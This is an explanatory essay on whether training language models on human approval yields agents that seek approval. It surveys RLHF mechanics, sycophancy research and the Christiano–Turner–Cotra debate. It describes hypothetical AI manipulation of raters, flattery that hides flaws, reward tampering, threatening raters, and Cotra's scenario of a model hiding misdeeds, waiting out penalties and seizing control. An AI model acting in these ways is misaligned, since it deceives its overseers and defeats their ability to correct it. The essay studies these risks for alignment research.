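# Does Training on Human Approval Produce Agents That Seek Approval?

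## Approval as a training signal and approval as a goal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI system's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they favour more likely. The method became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way. Anthropic, Meta and other developers have also used RLHF for their chat assistants. The judge is the overseer, meaning the person, alone or with assistance, whose approval trains or guides the system.

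Training a system on human approval may make approval its goal, which would give it a reason to mislead its overseer whenever that would win approval. Or the training may only strengthen habits and motives that are not aimed at approval, such as checking sums or being polite. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have argued about this for more than a decade. The question matters because either kind of system can please its overseer throughout training, so pleasing the overseer does not show which kind it is.

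### How ratings train an agent

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that must learn by trial and error to keep a room at 70°F. Its situation is the temperature of the room, and its possible actions are to turn the heater on or off. Its reward is just a number, 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Updates then make actions that led to reward more likely, and the thermostat gradually settles on something like "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise".

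For a chat assistant the situation is the user's prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the language model, which gives every possible answer some probability. Developers commonly update it by a policy gradient, a family of methods that make actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. In the oldest and simplest version the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e$$

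where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, α for the size of the step, r for the reward, b for a baseline such as the average reward, and e for the direction of change that would make the answer just given more likely.

Suppose an assistant has only two answers, praise and criticism, and gives each half the time. The overseer scores praise 8 and criticism 4, so the average is 6. If r is the score and b is the average, then r − b is +2 when the assistant praises, and the update makes praise more likely. When it criticises, r − b is −2, and the update makes criticism less likely, which also makes praise more likely. The score affects only the size and sign of the update, and in the standard set-up the model does not receive it as an input.

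The reward r can come straight from a person, who scores an answer from 1 to 5 or clicks a thumbs-up. An early algorithm called COACH used a person's positive and negative feedback directly in the update. But a training run needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides RLHF into two parts. One turns human rankings into a numerical reward, and the other raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the rest.

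The raw material is mostly comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden score and that the gap between the scores fixes how often one beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one scores a point higher, the rater has about a 73% chance of preferring it. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices, and the reward model can then score answers that no human has read. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, Lambert reports 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

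Approval in this sense is only a preference for one answer over another. Anthropic's early raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but Anthropic trained the reward model only on which answer they preferred. The preferred answer may be wrong, since it only has to look better to the rater than the other one.

Developers also rarely let the policy chase the score without limit. They subtract a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the model they started with. The ideal policy under that arrangement is

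$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where x is the prompt, y an answer and π_ref the starting model. A one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 7.4 when β is 0.5. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the formula is a good reason to care what dispositions the starting model brings with it.

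One variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and updates the policy directly on the human comparisons, so approval is still the signal. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human approval with a program's check of, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

The signal that trains an agent is a separate matter from what the agent aims at. The thermostat was trained on points, but the rule it learned is about temperature, not points. A thermostat is too simple to have aims in any rich sense, so the example cannot settle what happens in a language model. It does show that "approval trained this agent" and "this agent aims at approval" are different claims, and that the second needs its own argument.

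The field's usual terminology blurs the difference between a training signal and a goal. Lambert introduces the formula for expected reward as "the goal of an RL agent" and calls the reward model the "optimization target". These phrases are fine as descriptions of what the training procedure maximises, but the formula does not establish that they also describe the finished model's motives. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) separates the two by time. If an agent's training has a cut-off, training stops adjusting the agent at release, and from then on the agent only chooses actions. An agent that continues to learn after release is adjusted while it chooses actions, which makes the two easier to confuse.

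Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not generally become what a trained agent wants. Paul Christiano's December 2014 essay on approval-directed agents proposes that an AI system should choose each action according to how highly its overseer would rate that action after thinking about it at length.

Turner objected as much to the habit of treating reward as an agent's goal as to arguments that it is one. His appendix quotes a survey of reinforcement learning that describes the agent's job as maximising "some long-run measure of reinforcement", and one reader's review of the essay adds that some people take reward to be the target "by definition or by design". Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.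 An approval-seeker is a reward optimizer whose reward is approval, so it would choose a high rating for a bad job over no rating for a good one. An approval-shaped agent has motives that approval has reinforced, but those motives are not directed at approval.

Christiano's approval-directed agent is harder to classify because "approval" means something different there. *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano's later restatement on Arbital, describes an agent that picks the action the human operator would consider good "upon reflection". The agent predicts this judgement, which the operator may never make, whereas an approval-seeker cares about the rating it receives.

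| Agent | Does approval train it? | Does it aim at approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-seeker | Yes, in the cases under dispute | Yes, at the approval it will actually receive |
| Approval-shaped agent | Yes | No |
| Approval-directed agent | Perhaps; the design fixes how it chooses, and leaves open how its makers train it | It follows the approval it predicts the overseer would give on reflection, and does not work to obtain a rating |
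| Agent unconnected with approval | No | No |

Most of the difficulty is in distinguishing the agents in the top two rows, because the same training produces both and their records may be identical.

### A business plan with a hidden flaw

As a running example, suppose an overseer asks an assistant to review a plan for a company that sells boxes of ingredients for home cooking. A box sells for 40 dollars, and ingredients and packing cost 31 dollars, so the plan records a profit of 9 dollars a box. But the plan leaves out delivery. The assistant can work out from a courier's quote in the appendix that delivery costs 12 dollars a box, so the company loses 3 dollars on every box it sells.

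The overseer has not noticed. They are proud of the plan and tend to rate praise highly: a warm review would get 8 out of 10, and a review that opens with the cost of delivery would get 4. Given an afternoon with the figures, the same overseer would reverse themselves and give the warm review 2 and the warning 9. (The numbers are invented.)

The assistant can raise its rating in two ways. It can put the courier's quote next to the profit figure, do the subtraction, and convince the overseer that the warning is right. This is persuasion by good reasons, and there is nothing wrong with it, even if the assistant wanted a better rating all along. Or it can praise the plan and get the 8, which the overseer gives only because they have missed something. This is manipulation, which means raising the overseer's approval by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement instead of giving them good reasons.

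A rough test is whether the overseer would still approve if they knew everything relevant that the assistant knew. They would still approve of the warning, but not of the praise once they had seen the courier's quote.

The test catches some cases that a ban on lying would miss. A review that praised the market research accurately and at length but never mentioned delivery would be manipulative, even though every sentence in it was true. Kindness is harmless, though. An assistant that says the market research is good and then explains that the company loses money on each box has softened the news without hiding it.

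Manipulation in this sense requires no intention to manipulate, so an agent can do it out of habit. However, the assistant must have been able to find the flaw. An assistant that praised the plan but could not have found the delivery cost would only have made the same mistake as the overseer. Manipulation also differs from reward tampering. Manipulation influences the person, while reward tampering changes the mechanism that assigns the reward, for instance by editing the stored score from 4 to 10.

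The first of the four agents, the approval-seeker, compares the possible reviews by the rating each will earn, so it praises the plan and has some reason to steer the overseer away from the appendix. If it expected the overseer to read the appendix before rating, it would report the delivery cost, because that would earn the higher rating. Its honesty therefore depends on how likely it thinks the overseer is to catch a misleading review.

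The approval-shaped agent's behavior depends on what approval reinforced in the past. If its earlier overseers gave high ratings to reviews that found real errors, training may have given it a motive to find errors, in which case it reports the delivery cost and accepts its rating of 4. If they liked compliments, it may have developed a habit of complimenting, in which case it compliments this plan without considering the rating. It would keep doing so even if it were convinced that nobody would ever rate the review, whereas the approval-seeker would lose its reason to flatter.

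The approval-directed agent predicts what the overseer would think after that afternoon with the figures, so it gives the warning. The rating of 4 that it will actually receive does not affect its choice. Its weak point is the prediction, because if it models "reflection" as only a slightly longer look at the cover page, it will praise the plan too.

An agent might have no connection to approval if developers trained it on plans with planted errors and used a program to check whether it found them. It reports the delivery cost because training reinforced finding missing costs. It doesn't consider the overseer's pride, and it may not consider tact either.

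There is decent evidence that overseers overrate praise, though the tendency is weaker than the example may suggest. The literature calls the corresponding fault in a model sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of the truth. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed preference data collected by Anthropic and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also reports that raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

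*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question using three sets of preference data and a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins in favour of agreement often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An overseer may well overrate praise on a given subject, but these results don't show that human ratings teach flattery in general. The business plan is also an unfavourable example by design, since the person who wrote the plan also rates the review. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should separate those two roles for this reason.

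*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophantic behaviour grow stronger after RLHF, possibly because the preference data favour agreeable answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025. The flattery alone doesn't show that the model was seeking approval, because a model with a reinforced habit of agreeing would have flattered its users just as much.

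## The case that training on approval produces agents that seek approval

People who expect training on approval to produce approval-seekers argue that training strengthens whatever gets more reward. Once a model understands the people who rate it, they say, aiming at their approval gets more reward than following any habit.

### The selection argument

Paul Christiano stated the case briefly in a comment on Turner's essay. Developers typically use gradient descent, a long series of small changes to a model's parameters, to find policies that get a lot of reward. Christiano wrote that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform one like "try to complete the task", so he expects gradient descent to select the first kind over time. This selection argument applies to parts of a policy as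 well as whole policies, so a model might consult its expectation of reward in some situations long before it did so in all of them.

An example with made-up numbers shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the assistant that reviews business plans writes 100 reviews during training. Eighty go to careful overseers, who check the figures and recognise a good review. Ten go to proud overseers who have missed a flaw in their own plans. The last ten go to severe overseers whose plans are sound. These overseers distrust any review that finds nothing wrong, and would give an 8 to a review that invented a fault.

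| What the assistant does | Rating from careful overseers (80) | From proud overseers (10) | From severe overseers (10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what is true | 9 | 4 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Always praises | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Predicts the rating and writes for it | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.8 |

Constant praise earns low ratings because most of these overseers can see through it. Telling the truth earns high ratings, but the assistant that predicts each rating matches the truthful one with the careful overseers and beats it with the other twenty. Each time a proud overseer marks down a warning, the update makes warnings less likely in similar situations. The careful overseers' ratings do little to reverse this if the model can tell the two groups apart.

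The numbers also show why Christiano applies the argument to systems that understand the world well. If the predicting assistant mistakes a careful overseer for a proud one, it gets 5 instead of 9. If it makes that mistake with more than a quarter of the careful overseers, it earns lower ratings than the truthful assistant.

An assistant could also score 8.8 without considering ratings, by following rules to be truthful in general, flatter people who seem proud and find fault when people seem severe. On these 100 reviews it would tie with the assistant that predicts ratings, and Turner's side of the dispute emphasizes such ties. The predictor does better only with an unfamiliar kind of overseer whom the rules don't cover. So the selection argument is stronger when training is more varied.

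A sceptic may ask how a model that has never thought about reward would start. Christiano answered that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, began with nothing resembling the meaning of words, and gradient descent still took it from statistical associations to using meaning. He also denied that the model would first have to stumble on some exotic action, because reward and the intended task diverge in ordinary training unless developers take "extraordinary pains" to make the reward perfect. In the example, the model receives the 4 for an honest warning in the normal course of work.

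Christiano granted that this argument is not a proof. Gradient descent does not find the best possible policy, and rules of thumb may be faster or simpler than explicit reasoning about reward. But he claims that if one policy scores better than another, that is a strong initial reason to expect training to produce the better one, and that anyone who expects otherwise should explain what would prevent it.

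### How a model could learn to play for its ratings

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, developed the idea at length in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), through a story about an invented company, Magma, and a model it trains, Alex. The story assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that its training method scales up to a model that can do frontier science unaided, and that the company takes only the obvious safety precautions. Cotra thinks the second assumption is plausible enough to examine. She adopts the other two to see where they lead, without claiming that they are true.

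Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at a computer. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on varied tasks, including mathematics puzzles, games, software, factual questions and business advice. People judge the results, though they sometimes defer to a metric such as a game score. Cotra calls this "human feedback on diverse tasks" and stresses that each ingredient was already in use in 2022. Alex differs from models of that time in the scale, variety and difficulty of its training.

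On a narrow set of tasks, such as the 100 reviews, a model can get by on memorised rules, and a careful developer might even ensure that honesty always earned the most reward. Cotra argues that on a very wide set, a model does better by working out how to get reward in each episode, and that this advantage grows with the share of situations unlike any it has seen before.

Alex also develops what Cotra calls situational awareness, a cluster of abilities for understanding its own position. She describes a spectrum on which a video game character has none, a dog grasps that it is less likely to be scolded when nobody is watching, and a schoolchild understands a good deal about teachers. Alex would have more than any of these, like an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect essay grades. It spends much of its training dealing with raters, and it writes machine-learning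 code and reads about models like itself. Magma would want Alex to know these things, since an assistant that understands what it is and whom it serves is more useful.

Finally, raters make mistakes, some of them predictable. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding or softening this than by reporting it plainly. She expects the same problem with any set of raters. The model doesn't always need to lie to get more reward. It can seem more hardworking or sympathetic than it is, as a barista can earn more tips by acting more charming. It can also offer quick fixes whose downsides people underestimate, such as making a supply chain cheaper from day to day but more fragile in a rare crisis.

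Cotra concludes that Magma's training would push Alex towards "playing the training game". Alex would make its behaviour look as safe and desirable as possible to the people at Magma, and would knowingly disregard their intentions whenever that earned more reward. On this argument, Alex would become manipulative, for example by praising the home-cooking plan because it saw that the overseer had missed the courier's quote.

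When Cotra says that training gives Alex an incentive to do this, she means only that Alex would get more reward by doing it. Whether gradient descent would find the strategy is a separate question. She thinks it would, because otherwise deep learning would have to be powerful enough to produce a scientist but fall short in exactly the way that keeps the scientist honest.

She spends much of her case arguing that the obvious remedies would change how Alex seeks approval without removing its incentive to do so. Magma could have better-informed people rate how Alex treats less-informed ones, so that Alex would lose reward for lying to someone who thinks the Earth is flat. Alex could then write every answer for the best-informed raters Magma could plausibly hire, who have blind spots too. Asking Alex to justify its answers would help in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but much less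 in economics or policy, where a persuasive argument may be wrong.

Magma could also set traps, such as an apparent chance to hack the rating website, and penalise Alex for taking them. Alex would become warier of traps, but it might one day find a security flaw that depends on facts about computer hardware no human knows, and it could be fairly sure that this flaw was not a trap. If Magma later corrected the reward for misdeeds it discovered late, Alex would have reason to aim at the final, corrected reward and to avoid only the misdeeds that people might later detect.

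Straightforward honesty can at best tie with playing the game. It ties if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that manipulation would score higher, and Cotra thinks a few such situations are enough for playing the game to come out ahead. But with the invented numbers, if only one overseer in 1,000 is proud and the rest are careful, the predicting assistant gains 4 points over all 1,000 reviews, and loses them if it misjudges a single careful overseer. A few opportunities are therefore enough only for a model that almost never misreads its raters, or that falls back on honesty whenever it is unsure. Cotra's Alex, which can do frontier science, may be such a model, but a weaker model may not be.

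Cotra leaves open what Alex wants. It may care about reward itself, or it may have a mixture of other motives that grew out of its training. Even an Alex that wanted to help people would have to aim for high ratings, because training would otherwise keep pushing it away from acting on that wish. Her argument therefore predicts that Alex will behave in ways that win approval during training, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Only an Alex that wants approval for its own sake is an approval-seeker, but both kinds may behave alike for as long as the overseers control what happens to them.

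Later in Cotra's scenario, Magma releases many copies of Alex to do research and keeps training them on their results. People soon can't follow the work and can only rate crude signs of success, such as profits. Cotra expects Alex to seize control at that point whatever its motives, because almost any aim is safer once people can no longer change it. She thinks that if Magma caught and penalised an early attempt, Alex would mostly learn to wait. The takeover prediction assumes far more capability and freedom of action than the earlier claim about ratings and flattery.

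### Agents that search for the plan with the highest predicted approval

Some agents choose actions by search. They generate several options, use a learned predictor to estimate the reward of each, and take the one with the highest estimate. If the predictor was trained on human ratings, the agent optimizes predicted approval by design, whatever motives training gave its policy.

A simple version for language models is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the user receives the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose the review-writing assistant flatters in only one draft out of twenty, and the reward model has learned to give flattery an 8 and warnings a 4. With one draft, the overseer gets flattery 5% of the time. With several drafts, the reward model picks a flattering one whenever there is one, so the overseer gets flattery about 34% of the time with 8 drafts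 and about 81% of the time with 32, even though the assistant still flatters in only one draft out of twenty.

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free policy gradient methods, which do not plan with a model of the world. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that this leaves out the agents that matter most, since capable agents plan. His example was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and uses a neural network to judge positions it cannot play out to the end of the game.

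Gwern sees the network as only a store of precomputed search. Given enough time, the tree reaches the ends of games, the true results replace the network's guesses, and the program does whatever wins. He pointed out that programs with this kind of search give up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory more certain, and take large risks when behind, because the search counts only wins and losses, not the margin.

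Turner replied that AlphaZero mostly searches using its learned evaluation of positions, and that such a system need not be aiming for the reward signal. It may be pursuing something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree that reward was the system's main target if most of the optimizing came from run-time search on the reward signal itself, rather than from judgement the system had learned earlier.

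By that standard, approval is a harder case for gwern than chess is. A game of chess ends and the rules determine who won, so a search can reach the real reward. An overseer rates a review only after the assistant has sent it, so until then the assistant has only a prediction of the rating. More searching does not correct the prediction, and it may turn up reviews that the predictor wrongly scores too high. The agent is therefore optimizing an estimate of approval, which can differ from approval. This difference doesn't help the overseer of the home-cooking plan, because that overseer really would have given the praise an 8, and a perfectly accurate predictor would also choose it.

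In a second objection, gwern argued that the methods Turner's note covers can produce a policy that pursues reward even though they do no planning. Suppose there are two levers and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps pulling it if the experimenter stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever. But a network with a memory, trained on many such switches and shown the rewards it has received, learns to keep track of where the reward is. Even with its parameters frozen, it changes levers after a few failures, perhaps five.

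The second network could do this because it saw its rewards. A chat assistant normally sees no score, but it sees the user write "thanks, that's perfect" or "that's not what I asked for". If developers train an assistant on ratings of whole conversations, the highest-scoring policy may well be one that responds to these reactions and steers towards the warm ones. Such a policy would keep doing this after training ended. This is an inference from gwern's example, and it does not show that any existing assistant works this way.

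### When a person's satisfaction is the reward

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed agents to which the argument from planning would apply directly. Their preprint "Welcome to the Era of Experience" predicts agents that learn mostly by acting in the world and get their reward from things people can measure. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. To keep such an agent in line with what the user wants, Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward based on users' reports of how satisfied they are. They describe user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals as the lower-level one.

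Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of agents that learn and plan in this way, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). If the reward is a measured signal, such as the step count on a wearable tracker, the agent could take the tracker off the user and strap it to a paint shaker. A user who finds it there will complain, and that feedback could count against the agent. But a planning agent whose top-level goal is the user's satisfaction can avoid the complaint either by returning the tracker or by making sure the user never finds out.

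Byrnes expects such an agent to cooperate as long as cooperation serves it. He argues that learning what somebody wants does not make an agent care about it, just as a hunter can understand an animal's fear without wanting to spare it. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about what others want. An agent whose motives come only from a reward for steps, sleep and satisfaction has nothing similar, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would produce such drives. Developers can switch off a misbehaving agent, edit the reward and train again, but he thinks this will stop working once an agent can foresee it and plan around it.

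Byrnes's view of planning only partly supports gwern's position. A planner that looks far ahead relies mostly on a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward that trained it. Many people refuse an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would score highly, because they do not want to become addicts. Similarly, an agent trained on approval might end up wanting something else. Byrnes finds this no more reassuring, since an agent whose aims differ from its reward may try to change the reward to match them.

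*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, removes the fallible human to see whether the problem remains. Cohen describes the set-up in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He says the "ultimate example" of reinforcement learning might be a person at a computer who reports how happy they are with the world while an AI system tries to improve the world as that person judges it. The paper replaces the person with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly gives how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

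The agent doesn't start with a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and the agent's experience fits both explanations because the two numbers have always matched. It could easily test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. Doing so would give it a reward of 1 while the world stayed as it was, and from then on a planner that wants reward would have reason to protect the card. This is reward tampering, and it happens even though the box is always accurate.

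When an overseer replaces the box, the overseer forms an opinion and presses a key, and a computer stores a score. These have usually gone together in training, so the training data give little evidence of which one the agent will treat as its reward. Cotra considers the same possibilities. If Alex cares about the stored number, it has a reason to edit the record. If it cares about the keypress, it could threaten whoever presses the key. If it cares about what people believe, it could manipulate them with invented records of excellent work. She considers hacking the record more speculative than exploiting raters' biases while Alex is still in the lab, because people would regard the hacking as a serious breach and punish it heavily if they found out.

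### Which premises hold for present language-model agents

| Argument | What it needs | Does this hold now? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Ratings that sometimes reward something other than good work | Yes |
| | A model that can predict its raters well | Partly |
| | Training that reaches a policy aimed at reward | Disputed |
| Playing the training game | All of the above, with tasks too varied for fixed rules | Increasingly |
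| | For a takeover, vast capability and continued training while at large | Not in the form that Cotra describes |
| Planning | A search at run time that ranks plans by predicted approval | Only in some systems, such as those that use best-of-n |
| Intervening in the reward | A far-sighted planner that learns from its reward as it acts and can experiment on the channel | Mostly no |

The agents in the last two rows receive reward differently from an ordinary chat assistant. As Cohen points out on Hear This Idea, ChatGPT users cannot enter rewards as they chat, because the developers supply the rewards in training. An assistant that stops learning at release has no reward channel to interfere with afterwards, though it could still interfere with one during training. Byrnes also excludes current language models from his forecast. They learn much of their behaviour from human writing, so he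 is reasonably confident that a kind answer from one does not hide indifference. He adds that reinforcement learning on models' written reasoning has introduced a small but growing amount of callous behaviour.

The premise that models understand their training has gained the most support since 2022. Cotra noted then that GPT-3 could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. Current assistants can explain RLHF, including raters' tendency to prefer agreeable answers. But only experiments on trained models can show whether a model also chooses answers in order to please raters.

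Turner's claim is also harder to apply to models that reason at length before answering. Developers commonly train these models with policy gradients, so the claim covers them. But at run time such a model may write out several replies, compare them and pick one, which is a kind of search. A model reviewing the home-cooking plan could pick the draft it expects the overseer to rate highest, or the one it expects to stop the company losing 3 dollars a box. In the first case it is searching for approval, even though the method that trained it did no planning.

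## The case that approval shapes an agent without becoming its goal

The selection argument relies on comparing whole policies by their scores. In his essay, Turner instead starts from a single training update and asks which parts of the agent it strengthens. He admits that while writing his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, he still believed that a trained agent pursues its reward.

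Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". Turner also claims that a reward works more like a schedule of reinforcement, which builds up some habits of thought and not others, and does not express how good an outcome is. On this view, when an overseer gives a flattering review an 8, the score only makes the assistant more likely to write another one, and does not teach it that flattering reviews are worth 8.

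The first claim is that trained agents do not become reward optimizers. In Turner's illustration, a person would be one if they reliably chose the brain's reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. The definition depends only on choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for it.

The claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward a little, after they have come to care about other things. He later restricted the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO. Developers have often used PPO for RLHF. He suspects that much the same holds for many agents that plan. He makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, but doubts that real training approaches it.

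### What a policy gradient strengthens

In symbols, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\right]$$

Here J is the average reward that the policy π earns, and θ represents the policy's adjustable parameters. A run τ is one complete sequence of situations s and actions a, and R(τ) is the reward for the whole run. The term with the logarithm is the direction of change in θ that would make an action more likely in the situation where the agent took it. It corresponds to e in the simpler formula for a single answer. The formula describes letting the agent act, making each action it took more likely in proportion to the reward for the run, and averaging over many runs.

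Both sides of the dispute accept this formula. Christiano emphasises the left-hand side, because an update that increases J favours policies that earn more reward. Turner emphasises the right-hand side, where the update acts only on the actions the agent took. He argues that nothing there means "and the agent shall optimize for reward explicitly". The formula doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't include the agent's reasons for acting. If an assistant reports the delivery cost because it checks figures, the update strengthens the checking, but if it reports the cost because it expects a good rating, the update strengthens the habit of expecting and pursuing ratings.

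Turner's main example is a robot that learns to put trash in a can. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and the button triggers an update. While the robot works, its network is probably processing the trash, the can and its own arm, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates, and it considers pressing the button. Turner sees no reason why it would choose to. The resulting update would make it more likely to press again, but no past update has given it a desire for updates.

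This robot may still be unsafe. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that it would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. Pope classed this as seeking power, not reward. Similarly, an assistant with no interest in ratings might still want to control who rates it.

One objection is that the robot might think early in training "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it", and that training would then strengthen this thought about reward. In 2022 Turner answered by imagining that the robot works in a blue room. It could equally think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, do it", and nobody expects training to produce a robot obsessed with blue walls. But a robot that works in many rooms will soon see walls of other colours, whereas reward accompanies everything that training strengthens. Turner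 accepts part of this. He writes that if training covers tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them may reinforce thinking about reward, while only one task reinforces each task-specific habit. He adds that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded things.

In a reply to Christiano, he gave another reason to expect an agent to think about its task. An agent learning a maze has to distinguish exits from walls, because updates make it more likely to turn right when the exit is on the right and less likely to when a wall is there. It can find the exit without representing the place in the computer that stores its reward.

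Turner's argument applies less well to approval than to the stored reward. An assistant that reviews business plans doesn't need to know how the developers record its score. But it scores higher if it can tell proud overseers from careful ones, and the prompt it already reads contains the clues. So Turner's reasoning is more reassuring about reward tampering than about an assistant that learns its overseers' weaknesses.

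The same is true of Turner's reply to the textbook theorems which guarantee that some learning methods reach the best possible policy. One such method, value iteration, keeps a table of estimated values for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If a very rewarding drug were on the other side of the world, an agent trained this way would eventually travel there to take it. People don't behave like this. Turner argues that the theorems assume much more exploration than any real agent does, since an AI system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

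He is right that the theorems do not describe a chat assistant, which learns only from the answers it happens to give. But most language models will occasionally write a flattering review without any special exploration, and a proud overseer's score of 8 will reinforce it.

### An agent that turns down approval

A reader posted a story beneath Turner's essay to show how an agent trained on approval might choose not to win approval by deceit. Turner edited the story slightly and endorsed it as plausible. The reader warned that the story was not Turner's argument that everything would be fine, and did not necessarily reflect the reader's own view.

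The agent in the story gets a reward of 1 if a human approves of what it did and 0 otherwise. For much of its training, honesty and kindness win approval, so the updates strengthen whatever in the agent produces them. The agent comes to want to be honest and kind, and has no comparably strong desire to win approval by any means. Then it becomes capable enough to see that it could trick the human, and that the resulting reward would make it more inclined to trick people in future. It doesn't want to become that kind of agent, so it avoids actions that might lead to a trick. Since it never tricks anyone, no update reinforces tricking.

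The story works only if the agent doesn't stumble into deceit. Some training methods make the agent act at random a small fraction of the time (epsilon-greedy exploration). The story then holds only if a successful trick takes too many steps in the right order for random actions to produce it. More sophisticated methods have the agent explore what it considers promising, and this agent considers deceiving people very bad.

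The reader who wrote the story then doubted it, because training in a complicated environment should also reinforce a general habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and that habit could lead to subtle manipulation. The reader compared this to a person who likes other people and doesn't want to scam them, but has read about so many social tricks that they become a bit scammy anyway.

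One reply suggested that the habit would become more selective over time, with the agent trying new things unless they were likely to change its values for the worse. The commenter was curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime, and was unsure whether AI systems would be similarly selective. Another commenter thought the account was too confident about exploration, because play, deliberate experiment and working backwards from goals may be essential to advanced agents, and researchers understand them poorly.

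The home-cooking plan is a harder case for the story than these comments are, because the trick there takes a single step. Suppose that one in fifty of the assistant's reviews leaves out the delivery cost because the assistant didn't look hard enough. Proud overseers rate those reviews higher, so the updates make the omission more common. The assistant never considers a trick, so it never has a chance to refuse one. It ends up misleading people without having acquired a desire for approval. The story may be more realistic for elaborate deceptions, which an agent would have to plan. Even then, it holds only if the agent becomes honest before it works out how to deceive.

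### Turner's replies to the selection argument

Turner agrees that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. He denies that this alone shows that the selected policies aim at reward, and he gives three reasons.

His first reason is evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes, including through its relatives. It produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and hardly any who organise their lives around spreading their genes. So we can't infer that something aims at X just because we selected for X.

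This refutes the claim that selection always produces agents that aim at whatever it selects for. But Christiano claimed only that a policy's higher score is a strong initial reason to expect it to emerge. Turner conceded that this might be a good reason, but he wanted an account of the steps by which training would produce the policy.

Evolution may also be a poor comparison for a system that knows what approval is. No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not favour people who pursued it. Christiano made a related point about the human brain, which learns from reward during a person's life. He thought people's lack of interest in maximizing that reward was weak evidence about trained agents, because the brain does much more than search for policies that earn reward. For instance, he doubted that reinforcement alone explains why parents want their children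 to succeed.

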